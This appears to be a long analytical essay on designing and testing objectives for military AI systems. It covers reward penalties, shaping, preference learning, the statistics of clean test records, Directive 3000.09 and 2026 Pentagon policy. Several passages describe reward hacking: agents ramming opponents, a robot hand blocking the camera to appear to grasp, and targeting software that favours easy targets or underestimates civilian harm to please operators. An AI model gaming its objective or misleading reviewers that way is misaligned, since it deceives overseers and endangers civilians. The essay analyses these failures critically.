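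Some mistakes are also more likely to become public than others. The world heard about Minab because the victims were children and journalists could identify the missile from its fragments. If a system wrongly marks one man in a bombed street, the army may record his death as a correct kill. Reporters also have more reason to write about an AI system associated with a disaster than about one that prevented a disaster.

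For these reasons, no one has publicly proven that a bad objective caused a failure in any of the systems with trained components described here. That would be expected whether bad objectives caused one in a hundred or one in three of the wrongful deaths in which such systems played a part.

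## Designing a better objective

Designers must choose an objective long before an investigator could tell whether it failed. They can change how a system is scored, block some of its actions outright, or infer the scoring from people's behaviour and answers.

### Penalties

The most common fix is to deduct points for behaviour the designer wants to prevent. As with Hamilton's drone, the deduction has to exceed what that behaviour earns. Selmonaj, Szehr and colleagues (2025) set their penalties with this in mind in *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Their agents flew simulated fighters in two dimensions and earned between 1 and 2 points for destroying an opponent. An agent lost 2 points if an opponent destroyed it, 2 if it destroyed a friendly aircraft and 5 if it left the area. Even an agent that earned the maximum for destroying two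 opponents and then left the area would finish with a negative total (2 + 2 − 5 = −1), as the researchers intended.

The agents trained in fights of two against two, where each could earn at most 4 points from kills, but were tested in fights of up to five against five. If they also trained in the larger fights with the same rewards, the penalty would be too small, because a third kill would raise the total to 1.

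Discounting weakens the penalty even in the small fights. With their discount factor of 0.95, a deduction of 5 that comes 20 steps after a kill is worth about 1.8 at the moment of the kill. An agent that chases an opponent to the edge, destroys it for 2 points and can't turn in time therefore scores slightly higher than one that lets the opponent go and earns nothing.

The penalty for friendly fire also permits shots that put friendly aircraft at serious risk. Suppose a shot has a 60% chance of destroying an enemy, which earns 2 points, and a 30% chance of destroying a friend, which loses 2. Its expected score is 1.2 − 0.6 = 0.6, so firing is better than holding fire. Selmonaj and colleagues tried a stricter version in which the friendly aircraft that was hit also lost 2 points. Friendly fire fell, but many more fights ended in draws. They kept the original rewards because accepting some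 risk of friendly fire improved combat performance. That is reasonable in a simulation that measures success by wins, but an air force would have to decide how many draws it would accept to save one of its own pilots.

Small, frequent rewards can also outweigh a large penalty. The same team trained a separate policy for escaping, at first with penalties only. In one variant, they added 0.1 points for every step in which the aircraft was more than 13 km from its opponents and flying faster than 600 knots. The agents flew faster, left the area more often and lost more often. An agent that collects the bonus for 60 steps earns 6 points and loses 5 for then crossing the boundary, which leaves it with 1 point, while one that turns slowly inside the area earns nothing. The policy trained on penalties alone survived longest.

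The published reward for a kill may contain a mistake too. The paper describes one term as encouraging efficient use of ammunition, but as printed the term grows as ammunition runs out, so a kill with the last round would earn up to a point more than a kill with the first. This may be only a misprint, as with the signs in Lockheed's formulas.

Making every penalty enormous creates a different problem. Suppose each flight carries an unavoidable 1-in-10,000 risk of hitting a friendly aircraft, and a successful flight earns 50 points. A penalty of 1,000,000 points for a hit then subtracts an average of 100 points per flight, so the best policy is never to take off.

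### When withholding a reward is not enough

Agents can learn an unwanted tactic even when designers give no reward for it and expect them to ignore it. In *An Imitative Reinforcement Learning Framework for Autonomous Dogfight* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2024), simulated aircraft received 800 points for shooting down an opponent with a missile and none of those points for ramming it, but the agents still learned to ram.

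The other terms of the reward help explain this. At every step the agent lost points for its distance from the opponent and for any angle between its heading and the direction to the opponent. Flying straight at the opponent reduced both deductions. A collision that destroyed the opponent also appears to have ended the episode, which stopped the deductions.

Missile hits still scored higher than collisions, and the best agents used missiles. Agents trained with two of the weaker learning algorithms usually fired too early, and occasionally brought the opponent down by colliding with it. Withholding the 800 points therefore favoured the right tactic in agents able to learn it, but gave the others no reason to avoid a collision. An explicit penalty for ramming would have given them a reason if it exceeded the deductions they avoided by ramming.

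### Hard constraints

A hard constraint forbids the behaviour, whatever it would earn. Researchers often write it as

$$\text{maximise } J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(\pi) \le d$$

where J is the policy's expected reward, C is its expected amount of some harm, and d is the most the designer will tolerate. C is an average, however, so if it counts boundary crossings and d is 0.01, the constraint still allows one crossing per hundred flights.

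A stricter option is a shield, a separate program that checks each action before the system carries it out and blocks the forbidden ones. It has to look ahead, because an aircraft can reach a position from which every action breaks the rule. The more agile aircraft in Selmonaj and colleagues' simulation turns at up to 5 degrees per second and flies at up to 900 knots. If it heads straight for the boundary and stays at full speed, it needs about 5.3 km to turn away, so a shield that acted only at the boundary would be too late.

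Many of the limits that matter most in war depend on recognising something, and a hard constraint on these is only as reliable as the recognition. Detector B, from the earlier example, classed 18 launchers and 49 civilian trucks as launchers. Suppose a designer adds the rule "never fire at a vehicle that the detector classes as a truck". The rule blocks fire at 931 of the 980 trucks, which is much better than having no rule. But 49 of the 67 vehicles that the system may still attack are civilian trucks, and it could destroy all 49 without breaking the rule or logging a violation.

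Armed forces already use constraints such as lists of sites that nobody may strike. Such a list does not protect a school that the database wrongly records as part of a military compound. An enemy can also exploit such constraints by disguising launchers as aid trucks.

The designer could reverse the rule and allow fire only at vehicles that the system identifies as launchers with at least 99% probability. The system would destroy fewer trucks but also fewer launchers, and the rule would still rely on the system's probabilities, which may be badly wrong in a new province. Constraints are more dependable when they concern facts the system can measure well, such as its altitude or whether it has received an approval code.

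Safety constraints don't fix a flawed reward. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, points out that an agent can satisfy every safety constraint and still game a reward that misses the true objective. For example, a patrol planner rewarded for keeping reports of attacks down could avoid violent districts without breaking any rule about whom it may shoot.

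### Shaping that leaves the best policy alone

In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described the form of reward shaping that provably leaves the best policy unchanged. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is a guess at how promising the state is. At each step the agent receives its ordinary reward plus

$$F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

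where γ is the discount factor. Moving to a more promising state generally earns points, and moving back loses them. Over a whole run the extra terms add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = -\Phi(s_0)$$

because the amount added for arriving in each state cancels the amount deducted for leaving it. Only the potential of the starting state remains. It is the same for every policy, so the policies keep their order.

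In a simple example, a drone earns 20 points for identifying a launcher, after which the mission ends. The drone needs one step to get near the launcher and another to identify it, and the discount factor is 0.9. A designer might add 5 points each time the drone gets near the launcher, or use a potential of 5 near the launcher and 0 elsewhere, including after the mission ends.

| Policy | No shaping | Plain bonus of 5 | Potential-based shaping |
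|---|---|---|---|
| Approach and identify the launcher | 18 | 23 | 18 |
| Fly in and out for ever | 0 | 26.3 | 0 |

With the plain bonus, the drone scores more by flying in and out forever than by completing the mission. With the potential, it gains 4.5 points on the way in and loses 5 on the way out, which discounting reduces to 4.5, so the loop earns nothing and the scores match those without shaping. The drone still learns faster, because it gets 4.5 points for its first useful move instead of having to find the launcher by chance before it scores at all.

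Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that no other kind of added term offers this guarantee in every environment. The guarantee covers only the best policy, so training that stops early may end with a worse one. A badly chosen potential can also slow learning. If the original reward is wrong, shaping preserves the wrong policy.

Lockheed, Selmonaj's team and Li's team did not use this method in their published rewards. It could have helped Li's team with the ramming. If they had turned their distance penalty into a potential that fell to zero at the end of every episode, the agent would still have received immediate credit for closing in, but that term would have given it no overall gain from a collision.

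Frequent rewards may even reduce gaming. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) found less reward hacking with frequent rewards than with rare ones, based on 600 training runs in purpose-built simulations. Bringing the reward closer to the true objective helped more, but it is much harder to do.

### Learning from demonstrations

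Experts can often do a task well without being able to write down what makes a performance good. The simplest way to use their skill is behaviour cloning, which trains a policy to choose the action the expert took in each recorded situation. The expert's actions serve as labels, and the loss is the difference between the policy's action and the expert's.

Li and colleagues combined behaviour cloning with reinforcement learning. Their agent copied the expert when it estimated the expert's action was better than its own, and otherwise learned from the reward. The table gives the share of fights that ended in a missile hit, averaged over each method's best results from four training runs.

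| Agent | Opponent flies straight | Opponent weaves | Opponent circles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation alone | 100% | 73% | 65% |
| Best agent without imitation | 99% | 98.5% | 76% |
| Both combined | 100% | 100% | 96.5% |
| Expert | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Imitation alone did worst against opponents that manoeuvred. A small error takes the aircraft into a situation the expert never faced, where the clone has nothing to copy, so the next error is larger. The combination largely fixed this, but the paper's claim that it outperformed the expert holds for only two of the three opponents. Against the circling opponent, its hit rate and total reward were both lower than the expert's.

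The test is also easier than the word "dogfight" suggests. The opponents followed set flight patterns, and the expert was the simulator's own scripted autopilot, which supplied 20 successful episodes. The result shows an agent can efficiently learn from a script whose aims are already known. Copying a human pilot is closer to the real problem. Sandström and others trained a network on pilots' control signals in a 2022 study, which Li and colleagues cite.

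Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the reward behind an expert's demonstrations, so that the agent can pursue the same aim in situations the expert never met. Its main difficulty is that many rewards can explain the same behaviour. A pilot who never flies below 2,000 metres might be avoiding missiles, saving fuel or obeying a peacetime rule. The demonstrations fit all three motives, but the right altitude in a war without missiles depends on which one is true. Li and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Kong and others that used the technique in simulated air combat to fill in a sparse reward and so speed up training. That is a more modest aim than discovering what a commander wants.

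### Learning from comparisons

People who can't perform a task may still recognise which of two attempts is better. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Paul Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of short video clips of an agent's behaviour, asked which was better, and trained a reward model on the answers. People had to judge less than 1% of the agent's experience. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip this way, although a reward for backflips would be very awkward to write by hand.

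The weakness is that people reward what they can see. In the same line of work, a robot meant to grasp an object learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding it. A strike is harder to judge than a grasp, because two clips of collapsing buildings can look equally successful even if one building held a command post and the other held families. Comparisons should work better for flying, where a pilot can see most of what matters in a recording. Lockheed's engineers used a pilot's feedback, but only to adjust their rewards by hand.

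Armed forces now use some language models trained on people's comparisons of answers. This use isn't a test of such training on military tasks, because most of the people comparing the answers presumably didn't know that a targeting staff would rely on the models.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

Inverse reward design, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017, starts from a reward that somebody has already written. It treats the reward as evidence of what the designer wanted in the environment they had in mind. By Bayes' rule,

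$$P(R \mid \tilde{R}) \propto P(\tilde{R} \mid R)\, P(R)$$

Here R̃ is the written reward and R is a candidate for the true one. P(R) is how plausible R was beforehand. P(R̃ | R) is the chance that a designer who wanted R would have written R̃. This chance is high if training on R̃ in the intended environment leads to behaviour that scores well on R.

Suppose an engineer develops a supply vehicle on a range with roads and open fields. The reward deducts 1 point for each minute on a road and 3 for each minute in a field. The range has no hospital courtyards, so the reward has no penalty for them, and an ordinary agent would choose courtyards over roads. Under inverse reward design, the agent considers what reward the engineer would have written if the correct penalty for courtyards were 0, 5 or 50. The engineer would have written the same reward in each case, because the penalty makes no difference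 on the range. The missing penalty is therefore no evidence that the correct value is 0. The penalties for roads and fields are good evidence of the engineer's intent, because wrong values would have produced bad routes that the engineer would have noticed. A cautious planner then assumes something close to the worst plausible penalty for courtyards and stays on the road.

The original experiments used small grid worlds in which the agent met a kind of terrain that its designer had not foreseen. On a battlefield, the method could make a vehicle too cautious. Battlefields contain many things that were not on any range, and a vehicle that treats each of them as a possible disaster may never reach its destination. The method also needs some way to detect that a courtyard is new, which is impossible if the vehicle's camera registers only flat paving that looks like a road.

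### Asking the user

Mechergui and Sreedharan object that inverse reward design still looks for a single true reward. Their example of the two switches shows that there may be no such reward when the designer is wrong about the world. They want the system to look instead for the designer's expectations about which places to reach and which to avoid, because these stay the same even when the map is wrong.

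The expectation alignment method first works out which routes would be best on the designer's map. If any of these routes passes through a place, the designer must have accepted that place. A place that none of them pass through might be forbidden, and a place that all of them pass through might be a goal. The system then looks for a policy that, in the real world, avoids every possibly forbidden place and reaches every possible goal. If it can't find one, it asks the designer only about the places that prevent it from doing so.

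Suppose every good route on the planner's map crosses a bridge that has collapsed, and the only other route runs through the hospital courtyard. The planner's reward includes no penalty for entering the courtyard, because nobody expected vehicles to need that route. A vehicle that only maximised the reward would drive through the courtyard. Under this method, the vehicle would instead ask whether it needs to cross the bridge and whether it must avoid the courtyard.

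Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the method on grids of 9 to 144 squares. It asked an average of 1.4 to 14.25 questions, depending on the task, and took less than four minutes on the largest grid. It never chose a policy that broke an expectation, while a version of inverse reward design chose policies that broke an average of 0.9 to 6. But they had simplified that version by leaving out the probability calculation above, and it couldn't ask questions, so the comparison is weak evidence of how the original would perform.

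No person took part in these tests. The program looked up the correct answers, whereas a staff officer may be asleep, out of radio contact or wrong. The method also assumes that the system has an accurate record of what the designer believes about the world. If it had an accurate copy of the planner's map, it could report that the bridge was down, which might be the more useful message.

### Discounting uncertain rewards

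A system that can't ask can at least distrust rewards that look doubtful. Singha's method trains five estimates of each action's value and also collects reward ratings from several annotators. It then chooses the action with the highest adjusted score. With the settings used in the main tests, this is

$$J = \frac{\mu}{1 + \sigma_m + \sigma_h}$$

where μ is the average of the five estimates, σ_m measures how far they disagree, and σ_h measures how far the annotators disagree. Suppose striking a building has an average value of 10, with a disagreement of 3 on both counts, and waiting has a value of 4 with a disagreement of 0.2 on both. Striking scores 10/7, or about 1.4, and waiting scores 4/1.4, or about 2.9. The system waits.

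In a 10 × 10 grid with three traps that gave a false reward, the method cut visits to the traps by 93.6% compared with a standard learning algorithm. It did less well at the actual task, with an average score of 1.23. Reaching the goal earned 10 points and each of at most 80 steps subtracted 0.1, so any episode that reached the goal should have scored at least 2. The agent therefore missed the goal in at least some episodes.

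The annotators were simulated, and one gave much more erratic ratings at the traps than elsewhere, which helped reveal where the traps were. But in a smaller grid, the method cut trap visits from about 16 to 4 without any annotators, so disagreement among its own estimates accounted for much of its effect. Singha also tested the method on simulated walking and hopping robots, but not on a military task.

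Disagreement among models or analysts does not reveal errors they all share. Five models trained on the same outdated database may all estimate the same wrong value, and analysts who share a mistaken belief will rate a strike consistently. An enemy could also create confusion around sites to protect them.

Another flaw in the formula is that dividing by the uncertainty makes an uncertain harm look smaller. This matters for weapons, where every option may be harmful. Suppose one action has an estimated value of −10, with a disagreement of 3 on both counts, and another has a certain value of −2. The first scores −10/7, or about −1.4, and the second scores −2, so the system prefers the first. Singha's proofs about the score assume positive estimates, and a designer would have to handle negative ones differently, for instance by subtracting a multiple of the uncertainty.

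### Combining repairs

Designers can use several of these methods together. Shihab and colleagues measured the possible benefit using four broader remedies: rebalancing the reward, constraining behaviour, using several objectives and training against an adversary. Constraints alone reduced reward hacking by 28.1%, the least of the four, and adversarial training alone reduced it by 47.8%. All four together reduced it by 54.6% but lowered performance by 9.1%.

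The tests used games, simulated robots and other civilian tasks. Experts labelled 2,156 training episodes and found reward hacking in 21.3% of them. Cutting that rate by 54.6% would leave reward hacking in nearly one episode in ten. Shihab and colleagues expect worse results outside the laboratory, partly because conditions change and agents can learn to evade the detectors. In a war, the enemy would change the conditions on purpose.

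## Testing, rules and human command

None of these repairs is guaranteed to work, so an army still has to find out how the finished system behaves, usually by testing it. It then relies on rules and human supervision to deal with whatever the tests missed.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a system has the same probability p of a serious failure in every trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Testers can ask how large p could be before such a run would be surprising. By convention, surprising means a chance of less than 5%, so the limit is the p that satisfies

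$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 clean trials, a team can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. To claim a rate below 1 in 10,000, it needs about 30,000 clean trials. If the plan allows one failure, the team needs about 470 trials to support the 1% claim.

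At an error rate just under 1%, a system that proposes 1,000 targets a day would still get nearly ten wrong daily.

There are too few real flights to support claims of this kind. If all 21 of the X-62A's test flights in the dogfighting programme had been free of failures, they would have shown only that the failure rate was below about 13%. The teams also kept changing the software, so the flights didn't all test the same system. A simulator can easily supply 30,000 trials, but they measure the failure rate in simulation, which may differ from the rate in real flight.

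The trials must also be independent. Suppose a detector passes a test on 300 photographs, but a drone took them on ten flights, and the 30 from each flight show the same vehicles in the same light. If the detector tends to succeed or fail on all the photographs from a flight together, the team has about ten trials, and the limit on the failure rate is 26%.

In war, the hardest condition to meet is that the trials resemble actual use. Suppose a system completes 3,000 trials without a failure, which puts its failure rate below 0.1%. The enemy then finds a disguise that fools the system half the time, and uses it in a tenth of all encounters. The failure rate is now at least 5%, fifty times higher, even though the testers made no mistakes. Officers playing the enemy can invent disguises for the tests, but this covers only the tricks they think of.

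### When the test uses the training score

More trials don't help if the test measures the wrong thing. In the policy memo *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that such a system could learn to prefer low-value targets that are easy to confirm. In an invented example, a developer rewards the system whenever later photographs confirm that a proposed target was military, but the commander considers a command post ten times as valuable as a supply lorry.

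| 100 proposals of | Confirmed | Value to the commander |
|---|---|---|
| Supply lorries | 95 | 95 |
| Hidden command posts | 50 | 500 |

Training pushes the system towards lorries. If testers then try it in a new region and count confirmations, it will score about 95% again and pass. Thirty thousand more trials would measure that rate more precisely, but they still wouldn't take account of the commander's preference for command posts.

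A test of this kind can catch a system that learned the wrong rule. The search drone that flew to farmhouses would score badly once testers moved it to farmland. To catch a bad proxy, testers need a measure that training didn't use, such as ratings from officers who judge each proposal without knowing which system made it. Those officers may share the designer's assumptions. A contractor who learns that their ratings decide the sale will also start training for high ratings, so test teams have good reason to keep some of their measures secret until the end.

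### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012. The revised version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires enough testing to give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as expected against adversaries who adapt. A weapon must also complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off the attack or request further input. After a software change, testers must check that critical safety features still work.

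The directive leaves thresholds of risk and reliability to a senior official, and sets no maximum failure rate or minimum number of trials. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels". One team might therefore satisfy it with 300 trials and another with 30,000.

The directive's definitions fit the problem of bad objectives fairly well. An unintended engagement is the use of force against people or things that commanders or operators did not mean to target. If a drone bombs a firework display because its score counts every bang, that is an unintended engagement, even if the drone performed exactly as designed. But the directive doesn't require anyone to examine the objective function. The closest requirement is a review before development, in which officials must verify that the weapon's design and planned use, including its logic for selecting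 targets, account for risks to non-targets.

The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve each attack. The Arms Control Association points out that the 2023 version, like the original, doesn't explain what "appropriate" means, and Human Rights Watch (2023) calls the revision a missed opportunity to clear up such ambiguities. One definition for every weapon would be hard to write, because a ship's missile defences may have seconds to react while a drone may search for an hour. Without a definition, though, it is difficult to show that a design breaks the rule.

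Some weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before anyone fields them.

| System | Position under the directive |
|---|---|
| Drone that selects and attacks targets by itself | Needs both senior approvals |
| Missile that attacks a target an operator selected | Covered, but exempt from senior approval |
| Supervised defence of a staffed base or ship against incoming missiles | Covered, but exempt from senior approval |
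| Headquarters software that ranks targets for planners | Not covered, if it isn't part of a weapon system |

When there is an urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior approvals but not the testing requirements.

### Software that only recommends

Rosen and Anderson-Samways object mainly to the last row of the table. The directive excludes systems that are not weapon systems, so it does not cover a program that only ranks targets. They argue that this exclusion rests on a false presumption that human judgment is safe as long as a human makes the final decision. By the time an officer sees a ranked list, the software has already selected the targets, chosen the evidence shown for each one and estimated how many civilians would die.

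The boundary is also odd from an engineering point of view. The directive covers software that points out possible targets or ranks selected ones by priority when it is part of a semi-autonomous weapon. The same code on a headquarters server appears to fall outside the directive, although its mistakes could affect hundreds of strikes by different weapons.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to extend the directive to these systems. The extended directive would make one named person accountable for each engagement that involved AI-generated targets, require careful human review of every such target, and treat the software as a means or method of warfare that needs a legal review. They also want the systems to keep a readable record of their reasoning, which would help investigators even if the record isn't always reliable.

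Section 1533 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 may close part of the gap by having a team from across the Pentagon develop a standard framework for assessing AI models. Because the framework applies to models rather than weapons, it could cover the software that the directive misses. But assessing a model doesn't limit how it is used, and Rosen and Anderson-Samways ask the Pentagon to pay for more testing until the framework is complete.

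### Changes during 2026

President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to issue a new version of the directive in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He also called for a review every year, more often than the two to three years INSS had recommended. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) dates the memorandum to 5 June, so the deadline was 3 September. The Pentagon doesn't appear to have published an update by early December.

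The memorandum requires military AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour "to pursue a given set of objectives". The lorry-hunting system above would meet that definition, because it pursues the objective it received. Controllability is more useful here because the White House defines it as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and correct them, though people would still have to monitor the right outcome.

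The Pentagon had already revised its targeting doctrine in April, without announcing it. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, describes a new chapter on future systems in which AI starts an action and a human monitors it, whereas at present, according to the doctrine, a human starts it. The chapter adds that the speed of future wars may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The chapter and the reply could both be accurate, because the official was describing present practice.

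Other changes aim to get weapons to troops sooner. On 28 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo on defences against drones, summarised in ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Under the memo, approving officials are to use test results that another service or agency has already accepted, give interim approvals when testing points to low or manageable risk, and count delay as a risk. Two services with 150 clean trials each can validly pool them as 300 if the system and the conditions are the same, but the combined figure is misleading if one service tested over a desert and the other will defend an airport. The memo bars repeating a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk, so much depends on who decides what counts as the same use.

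Two days later Hegseth started Project Agincourt, which is meant to lead to an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027. Its leaders wrote in October that competitions, exercises and combat performance would determine which systems the Pentagon buys in quantity, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. Combat is the most realistic test, with an enemy that actually adapts. But to compare two drones, someone has to turn "combat performance" into a number. If that number is confirmed kills, manufacturers will have the same incentives that the body count gave American officers in Vietnam.

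A Senate draft of the next defence act would give a robotics command its own budget and the authority to run operational tests, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Testers may find it harder to report that a weapon doesn't work if they belong to the command that wants it. The plans are still changing, and on 2 December *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported new internal deadlines for the project.

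### Britain and the United Nations

Britain issued guidance on military AI in 2024. Simmons-Edler and colleagues consider it a stronger foundation than the American directive because it proposes third-party audits, operator certification and a ban on handing certain decisions to machines. But they note that it isn't binding regulation and doesn't settle how to validate a model that keeps changing after deployment. An outside auditor could at least ask whether the developer tested the system with the same score used to train it, a question the developer has little reason to raise.

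International talks on autonomous weapons began in Geneva in 2014, under the UN convention that bans blinding laser weapons. A group of government experts has been trying to agree on elements of a possible instrument, and it was due to report to the convention's review conference in late 2026. The group works by consensus, so a single government can block a text. But most states support further talks. In December 2024, 166 states voted for a General Assembly resolution to hold additional consultations, and only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against it. Such resolutions aren't binding, and the talks have not produced a treaty.

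One difficulty in the talks is agreeing on which weapons they cover. Critics of the American definition say it could include naval mines and heat-seeking missiles, according to Simmons-Edler and colleagues. Another influential definition covers only systems that expand their own abilities beyond human expectations without human intervention, which excludes almost everything armies now use. The directive does not define "appropriate levels of human judgment", which Scharre (2023) describes as a centrepiece of the American position at the UN, so the phrase is undefined there too.

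### Certifying a system for one use

*Breaking Down our "Red October" Moment for AI*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief by a former chief AI officer of the U.S. agency that analyses satellite images, proposes approving each model for a particular job rather than certifying it as safe in general. Testers would score the model's accuracy under the conditions of the mission. The article suggests using general-purpose models at most to organise the work, which narrower programs would carry out. Those programs would do only what someone asks and would have passed tests for it.

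This fits the statistics, because a 3/n limit applies only to a defined set of conditions. It also means more testing. A model with ten approved uses needs ten sets of trials, or 3,000 clean trials in total, to claim a failure rate below 1% in each. The certificate also loses its value when conditions change. Directive 3000.09 similarly requires a new senior review when a weapon's algorithms, mission, surroundings or expected countermeasures differ substantially from those already approved. Simmons-Edler and colleagues object that the directive doesn't define a substantial change or state how often a retrained model needs another review. This omission could matter more than anything in the original certificate if an army retrains its detector every week.

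The Cipher Brief also argues that safety and performance don't conflict, because the most accurate AI is the safest. That holds when the problem is a detector confusing launchers with trucks, but not when a system is very good at raising the wrong score, like the car that learned to stop on the motorway ramp.

### Regulating behaviour

Simmons-Edler and colleagues would apply stricter oversight to any system that meets two conditions. Its function must depend on machine learning that brings particular risks, such as failing in unfamiliar surroundings, and the learned part must contribute with some autonomy to decisions or advice on lethal force. A target-ranking program would qualify even if a human approved its results and the software sat outside the weapon, but Patriot's classification rules of 2003 would not, because they were written by hand rather than learned.

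Regulators would then set standards for how systems perform, including in conditions unlike those in training. The paper warns that validation can mislead. A developer might train a weapon on images from many climates but test and adjust it only in temperate Europe, until it fits European conditions so closely that it performs worse in the tropics. The paper favours evidence of real-world performance over explanations of how a model works, because explanations of complex models are hard to standardise.

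One proposal is for a voluntary group of states to write the standards and keep revising them, while each government tests its own weapons and keeps the details secret. This arrangement makes agreement more likely, but a government could pass its own weapon on a weak test without anyone else finding out. Developers can also train their systems to score well on published benchmarks. And meeting a standard for recognising vehicles doesn't show that destroying those vehicles serves the commander's purpose, so somebody would still have to review the objective.

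### Human approval and deference

INSS would let machines sort intelligence with some freedom but require immediate human evaluation and approval when a system designates or attacks a target. It considers the resulting delay worthwhile because people can use the time to judge civilian risk and legality, which it believes no current algorithm can do.

Much then depends on whether the person really makes a judgement. In experiments that Colin Holbrook and colleagues published in 2024, people had to distinguish enemies from civilians in ambiguous images and decide whether to kill them. A robot then gave a random opinion. When it disagreed, people usually changed their minds, and their accuracy fell substantially. Simmons-Edler and colleagues cite this as evidence that people trust such systems too much. However, nobody could die in the simulation, and trained operators might resist bad advice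 better.

Other evidence suggests deference varies with experience. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn gave an identification task to 9,000 adults in nine countries. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little tended to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. An army might reduce deference by training its operators well, but a short introductory course could increase it.

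A reviewer who defers to the software can let many more errors through. Suppose the software proposes 1,000 targets and 100 are wrong. A reviewer who studies each one and catches 80% of the errors leaves 20 wrong targets. If the same reviewer studies only one in ten and accepts the rest, about 92 wrong targets get through. In both cases, the records would show human approval for every strike.

Even a careful reviewer may miss a bad proposal, because the evidence for judging it often comes from the same software. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that a system may give operators the answers they want, for instance by underestimating civilian harm when an accurate figure would complicate the mission. The reviewer would then be checking the proposal against an estimate biased in the same way.

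Armies could measure how much human reviewers defer to a targeting system. Airport security staff sometimes see images of fake weapons on their X-ray screens, and supervisors record how many they catch. A targeting staff could put known errors into the review queue, with a reliable way to remove them before anyone acts on them. If reviewers caught all of 60 planted errors, the 3/n rule would put their miss rate for errors of that kind below about 5%. If they caught only five, their commander would know that human approval was stopping few errors of that kind.

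### Decisions to keep from machines

For some decisions, the acceptable failure rate is too low to confirm by testing. If a government wanted to confirm that the chance of a wrongful nuclear launch at each alarm was below one in a million, its testers would need about three million trials without a failure, all resembling real alarms. There have been very few real alarms, and a simulated one reflects its author's idea of how a crisis unfolds.

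Simmons-Edler and colleagues want a binding ban on AI systems that make nuclear launch decisions, even with human oversight, and either a ban or tight technical limits on AI that advises on nuclear strategy. They also want to ban "AI generals", systems that give orders to human soldiers, because people tend to overtrust a machine that sounds fluent and authoritative.

Supporters of automation reply that it could strengthen deterrence, since an enemy couldn't expect to prevent retaliation by killing or confusing the people in charge. A more general objection is that nobody has verified human launch officers with three million trials either. That is true, but people can sometimes notice that a situation doesn't fit their instructions. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged a warning of American missiles to be a false alarm, partly because he didn't expect a real attack to begin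 with so few. His case doesn't show how often other officers would do the same.

The American rules on AI and nuclear launches are less clear than they were. The Cipher Brief cited a 2024 presidential memorandum as a guardrail because it prohibited AI-controlled nuclear launches. The White House rescinded that memorandum and its associated guidance in June 2026, and the public text of the replacement doesn't mention nuclear weapons. Launch policy may not have changed, since it also depends on other documents, many of them classified.

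### The value of surprise

Requiring machines to be fully predictable would make them less effective militarily, because part of the value of AI is that it finds solutions people haven't thought of. Heron's agent beat an experienced pilot with attacks he had trained himself never to make. If commanders had to be able to predict every manoeuvre, they would rule out most of what the agent discovered, and an enemy who studied their approved tactics could predict the rest.

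Directive 3000.09 doesn't specify how much unanticipated behaviour is acceptable. It requires weapons to function as anticipated, but it calls for testers to analyse unanticipated behaviour and doesn't forbid such behaviour. The requirement might mean that officers can foresee each action, or only that they can foresee the limits within which the actions will fall. The second reading would allow an agent to invent tactics within those limits. A pilot may not know which way an agent will turn, but still be able to confirm that a separate program prevents it from flying below 1,000 feet.

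An army could also let agents look for new tactics in simulation and allow only those that people have examined. This would give it a finite list of behaviours to test, but the enemy might adapt before people finished examining them. The army would also have to reject good tactics if nobody could explain their merits in time.

The case for letting software act unexpectedly is strongest for manoeuvre, where it usually surprises the enemy, and much weaker for choosing targets. A commander may be pleased if the software finds an unexpected way to approach a radar, but has a reason to stop the attack if its criteria for what counts as a radar are unexpected.
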